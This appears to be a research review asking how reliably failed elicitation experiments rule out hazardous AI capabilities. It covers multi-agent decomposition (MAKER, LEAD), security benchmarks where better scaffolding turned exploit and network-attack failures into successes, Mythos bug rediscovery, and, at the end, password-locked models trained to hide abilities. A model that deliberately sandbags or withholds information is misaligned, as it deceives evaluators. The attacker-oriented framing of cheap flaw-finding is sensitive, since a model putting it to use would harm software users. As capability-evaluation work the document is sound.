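These studies give engineers a good answer about which design makes the best use of a given budget. An attacker, though, wants to know whether any design works at a price they can pay, and needing 5.5 times the tokens to draw level would do little to deter them. Yang and Shi's 450 conversations without a ceiling cost about $44, or roughly 10 cents each, including the simulated customer.

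The losses are little evidence of what the models could achieve together. An organiser can always use one member and leave the rest idle, so a group that scores below its own members must have a poor plan. The 70 per cent loss on PlanCraft shows how badly one plan suited the task, but it does not limit what a better plan could achieve.

The 260 configurations are also not a wide search, because they contain only four ways of organising a group, and Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts the same instead of tuning them to each model. Tran and Kiela tried five group designs, and Yang and Shi tried one. If Kim and colleagues had tested only the centralised design, they would have seen a clear gain only on financial analysis. The decentralised design was the only one to beat the single agent on Workbench, and on web research it gained 9.2 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the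 centralised design. Chance may explain some of these small gains, but they show how easily a team that tests one sensible design could miss a better one.

The studies do give good reasons to lower p, the probability that a working orchestration is within reach, for some tasks. If each step changes the conditions for the next, or if a worker needs nearly everything that earlier workers learned, most ways of dividing the task will do more harm than good. But this also lowers d, the chance that the experimenters would find a plan that works. Suppose a reader lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3 for such a task and sets d at 0.2 because good plans are rare. A failed experiment then lowers p only from 0.30 to 0.26, so most of the total reduction comes from knowing what the task is like.

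### Whether weak models gain the most

Under the 45 per cent rule, groups should help most when their members do badly alone, as the components in a decomposition experiment do. If the rule holds for such components, the many results in which strong models gained nothing from teamwork are poor evidence about weak ones. Kim and colleagues' own scores give the rule mixed support, because a low single-agent score seems to leave room for improvement without guaranteeing it. Single agents averaged below 0.35 on three benchmarks, and groups made a large gain on one, a modest gain on another and almost none on the third.

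Part of the pattern may also be a statistical illusion. If a model has an unlucky run on its own, its baseline is too low, and a group that performs normally appears to have helped. Yang and Shi work out the size of this effect. Let β be the true slope relating a group's gain to its members' ability, and let λ be the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences in ability. The measured slope will then tend towards

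λβ − (1 − λ)

If ability makes no difference to the gain (β = 0) but a fifth of the variation is noise, the measured slope will be −0.2, and groups will seem to help weak models more. The check in which the rule succeeded 15 times out of 16 could have this problem, because it compared groups with baselines from the same 20 tasks. To avoid it, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. The slope was then −0.41, but its confidence interval ran from −1.51 to 0.68. Because that range includes zero, the result doesn't settle whether groups help weak models more.

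Weak models may also be worse at working together. Yang and Shi cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that small models fail to collaborate below a certain level of ability, and in Sun and colleagues' divided puzzles the weakest models lost the most. But more capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes tests in which helping others carried no penalty and the models had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Some capable models withheld information for no benefit. Explicit rules, which an attacker could write as easily as a researcher, roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate.

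Adding a strong model to organise weak ones may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues tested centralised groups that mixed strong and weak models on one web research benchmark. In all three model families, groups with strong workers and a weak organiser did better than groups with weak workers and a strong organiser.

None of these comparisons covers the case that matters most for hazardous tasks, where every component scores close to zero. A component that completes the whole task 30 per cent of the time clearly has the abilities it needs, but one that never completes it may lack an ability, or may be able to do every step but not a long series of them without an error. A component that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a hundred-step task about once in 170 attempts, so it will probably score zero in a test of 50 attempts. Testing the steps separately would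 show whether a component lacks an ability or only makes occasional errors.

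## The Tower of Hanoi, where a finer division of the task reversed a failure

In 2025 researchers reported that AI models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle beyond a certain size, but models then solved a far larger version when the work was divided differently. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so the solution quickly gets longer as disks are added, although no single move gets much harder. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

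### Failures in the summer of 2025

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time and began to fail at eight. With ten disks it often made its first mistake around move 100, and with twelve it went wrong before move 50. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less, although it had plenty of its token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

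Within days, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the failures on the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution fits within a 64,000-token limit only up to 12 or 13 disks. Most models had failed before nine disks, which Lawsen attributed to their cutting long answers short. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the moves, they did very well with 15 disks and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

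Asking for a few moves at a time did not fix the failure, so long answers were not the whole problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) reports a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a fixed number of moves, and each new request started from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight. In a second design, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. The pair did worse and was already struggling at four disks. In most trials it made only legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

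Results did improve on another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen had noticed that some of Apple's versions have no solution. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs, though it still struggled with five pairs and a boat that held three. The improvement came from correcting the test rather than from dividing the task.

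The July study tested decomposition and got a negative result. The result was fairly persuasive, because the study answered the leading objection to Apple's test and tried two designs. A careful reader could have concluded that dividing the puzzle among several calls to a model doesn't help.

### One move per call

In November 2025 a system called MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks and made no errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built it from many calls to one small non-reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, and describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. OpenAI had released that model in April, before Apple published its results, so all of the composite's components were already available at the time of the failures.

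MAKER has three parts. The first is dividing the task so that each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy of two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. Kim and colleagues' groups performed up to 70 per cent worse on sequential planning, but the strict sequence does no harm here because the position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs.

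The second part is voting. MAKER asks for the same move in separate calls until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The third part discards suspicious replies, those that are longer than 750 tokens or don't follow the required format, before they count as votes. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce the number of moves on which two votes were both wrong.

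To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often each candidate got a single move wrong and combined this with its price per token. They calculated that gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes for a 95 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle, which meant more than three million calls. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, at 20 cents per million output tokens, had the lowest projected cost, but they found OpenAI's service more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B. They estimate that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Cognizant (2025), whose laboratory built MAKER, also names these two small models as the most reliable per dollar.

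### When voting helps and when it backfires

Let p be the probability that a single reply is correct, and suppose that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. The probability that the correct answer is the first to lead by k votes is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because every sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins has a counterpart in which the wrong answer wins, made by changing each correct vote to a wrong one and vice versa. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so the counterpart is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. This factor is the same for every pair, so it is also the ratio of the chance of a wrong decision to the chance of a correct one.

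The table shows the formula's results for a model that is right 99 times in 100 and one that is right 40 times in 100. The third column is the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. When k = 1, the first reply decides, so there is no voting.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move, p = 0.99 | Chance of solving 20 disks, p = 0.99 | Chance of a correct move, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
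| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 0.16 |

For the better model, each extra vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely. The number of votes grows much more slowly. With a required lead of k, a move needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, which is 3.1 for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four. Going from three to four takes a third more calls and raises the chance of finishing from 0.34 to 0.99. An experimenter who stopped at k = 2 would have seen every run fail, and might well have concluded that voting was useless.

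For the weaker model, voting makes the result worse, because the wrong answer is more likely to build up a lead. Voting can still work for a model that is usually wrong, provided no single wrong answer is too common. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are spread over twenty different answers, the correct answer still gets the most votes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. Their formula also treats votes as independent, which was nearly true here. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong in both runs. But one move in the full run needed 18 votes before the right answer led by three.

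The size of the pieces matters too. If each call makes m moves, two replies agree only when all m moves match, which becomes less likely as m grows. According to Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the cost grows roughly in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. With p at 0.99, pieces of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves, and pieces of 500 moves about 150 times as much. A team with a fixed budget could therefore succeed or fail with the same model and voting rule, depending on how many moves it put in each piece.

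This partly explains the earlier failures. At one error per thousand moves, single-move calls without any voting would solve eight disks about 77 per cent of the time and ten disks about 36 per cent. Following a known strategy one move at a time would often have been enough at the size where the July experiment failed, and voting became essential only for much longer puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had supplied a method without dividing the task, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had divided the task but kept Apple's original prompts with minor changes. Supplying a method and dividing the task may each help little without the other, in which case testing them separately would miss a combination that works. However, the three teams used different models, so comparing their results can't prove this.

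Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible reason why a model makes single moves well but long runs of them badly. They propose that tiny errors occur in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier parts of a text that matter for the next token. These errors add up as a repetitive task gets longer, until the model produces a wrong token. Accuracy then stays close to perfect for short tasks and falls for longer ones, which can look like the loss of an ability. Their formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, though it failed completely in one example.

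### A second puzzle, where single moves were too small

Dividing a task as finely as possible is not always best. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried asking for one move per call on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. A row of cells holds n red checkers on the left and n blue ones on the right, with an empty cell between them. The player must swap the two colours. A checker moves only forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 for 13 checkers a side. Pushkin and Abbé put the optimal strategy in the prompt, as MAKER's builders had, but with OpenAI's o4-mini the single-move division still failed beyond 11 checkers a side.

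The cause was a few hard moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across moves, and its error rate per move was at most 8 per cent for puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Voting can't correct such errors (see the p = 0.4 column). Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't detect the mistake either. Pushkin and Abbé ran this test without MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious replies, but they doubt that the rule would catch an error the model makes consistently and confidently.

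The mistakes were trivial. In most of them, the model chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini left out a red checker from a long row of red checkers, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one to a long row of blue checkers. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, but they didn't test this. They also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group might do better than copies of one model.

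LEAD addresses this by making some of the pieces larger again. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to play eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. It keeps only the continuations that match the moves already made, and chooses the next move by a vote among them. The extra context can help a lot. In the puzzle with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its reply began with that move, and every time when its reply began two moves earlier.

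With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56 per cent of puzzles with 12 checkers a side and 76 per cent with 13. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers a side and 80 per cent of those with 17. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per puzzle for o4-mini with 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for single moves with voting. It used 43.5 million for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, compared with 2.1 million. Without the overlapping continuations, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles with 13 checkers.

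### What people supplied

None of these composites had to work out how to solve its puzzle, because people defined what counts as a step and put a winning strategy in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately tested only execution (following a plan) and not insight (finding one). Ordinary software could also produce all the Tower of Hanoi moves from a textbook solution, without any AI model. The researchers reply that they wanted to find out whether models can carry out a very long task reliably, and a puzzle with known answers made that easy to check.

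The puzzles are also unusually easy to pass from one call to the next. A short list describes the whole position, nothing is hidden, and nothing changes between moves. In a code audit, a model may need many earlier findings, and no list of fixed length is sure to include the right ones. Votes are also harder to count in an audit, because two models may describe the same defect in different words and something has to decide whether the descriptions match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model for this, though it could make mistakes too.

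They did take a first step towards composites that plan for themselves. In a small experiment on multiplication, copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways of splitting a problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Schools teach a method for multiplication too, so the models probably did not have to discover a new way to split the problems.

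How much the human contribution matters for misuse depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has a complete procedure, but lacks the patience or labour to carry it out, could divide the task as these researchers did. MAKER does not help if nobody knows how to divide the task into steps that a weak model can do. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

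Apple's measurements are still an accurate record of what its models did when they had to write out every move in one answer. They were poor evidence about what such models could do under another arrangement, and so was the July experiment, even though it was designed to test one. We can't learn from this case how often failed decomposition experiments miss a working plan, so we can't use it to estimate a general detection rate. Researchers knew from the start that the puzzle could be solved by simple steps, so they had good reason to keep trying after the first failures. With a task that no arrangement of weak models can do, the same persistence would have produced only more failures.

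## Security tests that gave a different answer when repeated with a better system

Several teams have also repeated failed tests in computer security, which is much closer to the hazardous tasks than the Tower of Hanoi is. With a better system, they got far better results from the same model. Most of these tests used one model with tools, not a composite, but they are still relevant to composites because an experimenter can organise one model's work as badly as a group's.

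### Meta's benchmark and Google's Naptime

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested whether models could exploit flaws in small programs. They generated most of the programs at random, so that models could not have memorised them, and planted a flaw with a known solution in each. One set contained buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A model scored 0.5 for causing the overflow and 1 for also producing a specified effect. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and most models scored 0. The team concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

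Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated the test with a system called Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 0.71 with one attempt per program and 1.00 with ten. The table compares Naptime with their re-run of Meta's original prompt.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
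| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta's prompt contained the whole program and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Under Naptime, the model could reason at length and work in up to 16 steps. It could look up parts of the code, do calculations in Python, and run the program in a debugger to see the effect of the input it had written. Software checked every proposed solution, so the model could try several independent approaches and keep whichever worked.

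Glazunov and Brand did not remove these changes one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They did test extra attempts separately, but twenty attempts with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20. Every success was partial and worth 0.5, so they expected the score to level off at about 0.50. The original low score was a search error, so running the same test more times would not have corrected it.

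Meta's prompt did not tell the model that it had to exploit a memory flaw, and Naptime at first left this out too. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model must be fairly capable to benefit, because it has to request code, write a working script, run the program and report the result without a mistake at any step. They expected the extra sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and thought simpler tools would help smaller models, but they reported no test of either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score is therefore another negative result that a better system might overturn.

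The gain was smaller on Meta's other set of memory flaws. Glazunov and Brand report a new best score of 0.76, compared with 0.24 in Meta's paper. But they had added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which also raised scores with the original prompt. They then found that many of the programs had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. With the tool added and the easy solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with 20 attempts at the original prompt and 0.55 with 20 attempts under Naptime. That is still a clear improvement, but less than half the rise from 0.24 to 0.76.

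They also warn against reading too much into the perfect score. Every program in the benchmark has a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of the work in real security research is finding the right place to look.

### Two more tests with the model held fixed

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research worked on puzzles from a security contest for high-school students, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Google DeepMind had earlier reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 puzzles. The Palisade team eventually solved 81 of 85, but with different models and slightly different puzzles.

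Their own experiments give a fairer comparison. With the benchmark's standard set-up, GPT-4o solved 30 per cent of the puzzles in one attempt and 50 per cent within ten. The final system had the model write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through, and gave it more turns and more software tools. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 92 per cent within five attempts. Using OpenAI's stronger o1-preview for the planning step raised this only to 95 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on a stronger model.

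The team removed or changed several parts of the final system, one at a time. Apart from replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model, no change lowered the number of solved puzzles by more than 8 from the original 81.

GPT-4o may have seen some of the puzzles during training, since the agent sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different puzzle. A follow-up experiment did not settle the question. Leaked answers would inflate the 92 per cent result, but they explain the rise from 50 per cent less well, because GPT-4o had the same training in both set-ups.

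Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, reversed a negative result that looked more careful than Meta's. They built 40 simulated computer networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted a success when a system reached at least one protected asset. They first tested existing systems on ten of the networks, with several leading models and repeated runs. The best of these systems used a prompt they had written with an expert at a leading AI developer. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on only 3 of the 40 networks.

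All the AI systems in that first comparison used a model to write detailed commands, so their failures were far from independent. The best one carried out between 1 and 30 per cent of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the model. In Incalmo, the model chooses a task in general terms, and specialised agents built by the researchers carry it out. With the same Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. Singer and colleagues report that smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded on most of them.

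Much of the skill in Incalmo comes from the people who built those agents, and the tests used only known types of flaw. So the result shows that a person with security expertise can build the missing part once and let a modest model do the rest, not that Sonnet 4 could always do the whole job and only needed better instructions. Singer and colleagues have published the code, so others no longer need to build that part themselves.

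### Small models and the flaws found by Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave examples of serious flaws the model had found in widely used software, including a 17-year-old memory error in the operating system FreeBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort asked whether small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair security flaws.

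He gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function, explained what it did and where its input came from, and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. GPT-OSS-120B explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained it partly. The other six did worse, including Qwen3 32B, which said the code was sound.

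A reader then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on GPT-OSS-20B, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this check with seven models and published the results as an update. The models reported a vulnerability in all 20 runs on the flawed function, but also in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired one. If code has a 0.5 chance of being flawed, a report from a model with those rates would raise that chance only to 0.59, by Bayes' rule. GPT-OSS-20B reported a vulnerability in every run on both versions, so its reports gave no information about whether the code was flawed.

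Fort argued that a larger system around the model could filter out the false alarms, and he reported a test of that idea in *System Over Model*. His scanner handles each file in three stages. First, a model writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. In a second call, the model uses the briefing to look for flaws, with prompts designed for common memory errors. In the last stage, the model reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code, then another call makes the final decision. The scanner is a simple composite of copies of one model in different roles, and it doesn't run any code or plan its own search.

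Three models took part in both tests. The table shows how many of three runs gave the correct answer, which was to report the FreeBSD flaw in the original code but not in the repaired code.

| Model | Function alone, flawed | Function alone, repaired | Scanner, flawed | Scanner, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
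| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B's apparent improvement from useless to fairly reliable is hard to interpret because the tests differ. The scanner had to search a 1,653-line file, which is harder than judging one function. It also made many more calls to the model. Most importantly, the scoring changed. When the models saw only the repaired function, any claim that it was vulnerable counted as an error. The scanner passed if it did not report the repaired flaw, whatever else it reported in the file. A scanner that never reported anything would have scored three out of three on the repaired code.

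The samples are also tiny. A system that gives the right answer only 37 per cent of the time still gets three out of three in one test in twenty. The apparent reversal appears in only one model. GPT-OSS-120B had no errors to correct, while Qwen3 32B did worse on the flawed code and no better on the repaired code.

Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the scanner's own review. He ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and was preparing a fix, and the project's security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. Fort says the model calls for this and the related experiments cost under $100 in total.

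The kernel scan is better evidence than the tests on known flaws, because nobody had told the models where these bugs were. But the small model didn't find them alone. A person with security expertise and stronger tools chose among its suggestions, so the system was a composite with a human organiser. Fort does not say how many of the top candidates were false alarms. He also argues that a scan of any folder containing the Mythos flaw would have found it, because the scanner checks each file separately. That may be true of the scanner's raw output, but he did not show that this flaw would have ranked among the 30 or 40 candidates he examined.

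### How much of the answer came with the question

Critics mostly attacked the test with the isolated function. Becker and Martin (2026), in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, argue that recognising a flaw in the right function is the easiest step, and that the hard parts are choosing what to examine among thousands of files and separating real flaws from plausible ones. A model that calls all code vulnerable will always flag the flawed function when shown it. Their employer, Theori, sells a system for finding flaws, as do most of the companies in this dispute.

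Fort concedes much of this. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and admits that some prompts contained hints. But he replies that any good system would narrow the search before using a model to assess what remains.

A hint spoils a positive result only if an attacker couldn't supply it. The sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash described the task, which any attacker would do. An attacker wouldn't know the location of an undiscovered flaw, but a system can get round this by showing the model every function in turn. The drawback is that the model will raise false alarms about many of the other functions.

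Suppose a file has 42 parts, one of which is flawed, and a model wrongly reports a vulnerability in sound code 13 times out of 19, as Fort's models did with the repaired function. The one real report will come with about 28 false ones. The true number may be lower, because ordinary code probably looks less suspicious than code that someone has just repaired. But across 35,000 files, even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more reports than a person could check. Automatic checking can make false alarms easy to dismiss, as it did in Naptime, but building the check may take considerable skill when the flaw is deep inside an operating system.

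Mythos provides a rough comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8 per cent of those to be real. The reviewed flaws may not be typical of the rest, but Fort gives no equivalent figure for his scanner.

Neither of Fort's studies produced a working attack. He asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and many of the answers looked plausible, but he did not test them. None of the models found the method Mythos had used to overcome a practical obstacle. Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos rested partly on its ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Becker and Martin cite results on part of the Firefox browser, where Mythos built a working exploit 181 times and the earlier Claude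 Opus 4.6 about twice in several hundred attempts. AISLE's results concern finding flaws, so they can't show that small models could carry out the whole hazardous task.

### Repeating the Mythos tests

Several teams ran their own tests on the same flaws in April and May 2026. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, reported its test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The company gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times on the FreeBSD file and eight times on the OpenBSD one. No answer was fully correct. The models did considerably better when they received only the faulty function.

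The scoring was strict. Given the isolated FreeBSD code, all three leading commercial models identified the right function and the nature of the flaw in every run, but none received full marks because their answers omitted one technical detail. Strict scoring does not explain why Opus 4.6, given the whole OpenBSD file, picked the wrong function all eight times.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a very different result for Opus 4.6, which found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. The company, which also sells security software, first had the model plan how to divide a file into parts. A separate copy of the model then examined each part and could consult the rest of the code. If this arrangement made no difference, and three of the eleven runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that all three would be Vidoc's is 1 in 165.

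GPT-5.4 also found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, whereas with Semgrep's simple prompt it had named the right function in only two of eight. Vidoc's system split the FreeBSD file into 42 parts and isolated the faulty function in one of them without being told where the flaw was. This answers part of the complaint about AISLE's first test, although Vidoc's runs still started from the right file. Vidoc says scanning a file cost less than $30. Scanning all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel could cost up to about $1 million, so most attackers would first need a way to choose among them.

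With the same arrangement, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and neither it nor Opus 4.6 fully identified two other Mythos flaws. Both are strong models, so Vidoc's success is little evidence of what groups of much weaker ones could do.

The one academic team, at University College London, had mostly negative results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file for each of six flaws and tools for reading the code. Each model made three attempts per flaw, and 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. Five of the successes were by GPT-5.5 and one was by the model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7. That model's listed identifier contains a May 2025 date, so it may have been the older Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2 never succeeded, although a model of that name had recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort supplied the function.

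David and Gervais found that the models often picked other suspicious code early and stuck with it. This probably hurt the results more in their system because each worker submitted only one finding. Vidoc's system had a separate worker for every part of the file, so a false lead in one part didn't stop another worker from finding the flaw. David and Gervais kept the system fixed to compare models fairly, and they say the models might succeed with other elicitation methods.

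The table brings together the results for the two flaws that most of the teams tested.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenBSD flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated function | The faulty function, with some explanation | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully, 1 partly |
| Fort, scanner | The whole file, in three stages | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
| Semgrep | The whole file and a simple prompt | 0 of 40 runs fully | 0 of 40 runs fully |
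| Vidoc Security | The file, divided up by the model | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | The whole file and reading tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Becker and Martin | A chosen part of the operating system | Yes | Yes |

Becker and Martin used Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Their system chose which functions to examine, but they had pointed it at the parts of each program where Mythos had found flaws. For OpenBSD, that meant about 29,000 lines of code. They say people did not guide the scan, but they do not report how many runs they made.

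The FreeBSD flaw provides good evidence that organisation matters. Small models could recognise it, and a simple scanner found it in most runs, while a bare prompt failed even with much stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B explained the OpenBSD flaw when given the function and a hint about the relevant arithmetic, so at least one small model could follow the reasoning, but none of these teams showed a group of small models finding it in a whole file. That negative result still stands, although Fort's scanner may never have had a chance to find the flaw.

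### Reversals that reach print

These cases prove that some models that failed a test could have passed it with a better system. They don't show how often this happens, because teams are more likely to publish a surprising success than another failure. Suppose 40 teams repeat a failed test with a better system, and 10 succeed. If 9 of those 10 publish, but only 3 of the other 30 do, readers will find 9 reversals in 12 reports, a rate of 75 per cent, when the true rate is 25 per cent.

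Press coverage can add to the effect. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that small open models were finding the same bugs, while the body of the article mentioned the failures on repaired code and on the OpenBSD flaw.

Selection can also happen within a study. Fort tried his scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably found only a handful. He presented in detail the one that the models detected most reliably. He discloses this, and adds that the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's more complex findings. A reader who saw only the table of results would get a much better impression of the scanner.

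Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's published examples are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. If Anthropic chose flaws that were easy to explain, those flaws may also have been unusually easy for smaller models to recognise.

People also choose which failures to test again. Glazunov and Brand returned to Meta's benchmark because its method conflicted with their experience of security research, and a prompt that forbids reasoning is an obvious fault to fix. Other teams are less likely to repeat a failed test without such an obvious fault, and the result is probably less likely to change if they do. The reversals are therefore a poor guide to how often careful experiments detect a capability, though Singer and colleagues' result shows that a negative result from a well-resourced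 test can be wrong too.

Some successes must also be missing from the record, since attackers who find a working arrangement have good reason to keep quiet. Nobody knows whether these outnumber the unpublished failures. Some failures were published, by Semgrep and by David and Gervais, and Turtayev and colleagues mention that a more elaborate search method did no better than their simple one. To get a usable estimate, researchers would have to choose a set of failed tests before knowing which looked easy to overturn, repeat all of them, and publish every result.

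## Experiments in which the hidden capability is known to be there

The security tests could not give a detection rate, because nobody knew beforehand which failed tests had missed a real capability. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability and then trying to bring it out again. They can show at any time that the ability is there, so they can count every failure to find it as a miss.

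The usual measure is the share of the concealed performance that elicitation recovers. If a model scores 20 per cent with its ability hidden and 60 per cent with it revealed, and elicitation raises the hidden score to 50 per cent, it has recovered 30 of the 40 concealed points, or 75 per cent.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding test, for instance, a seven-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The team then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

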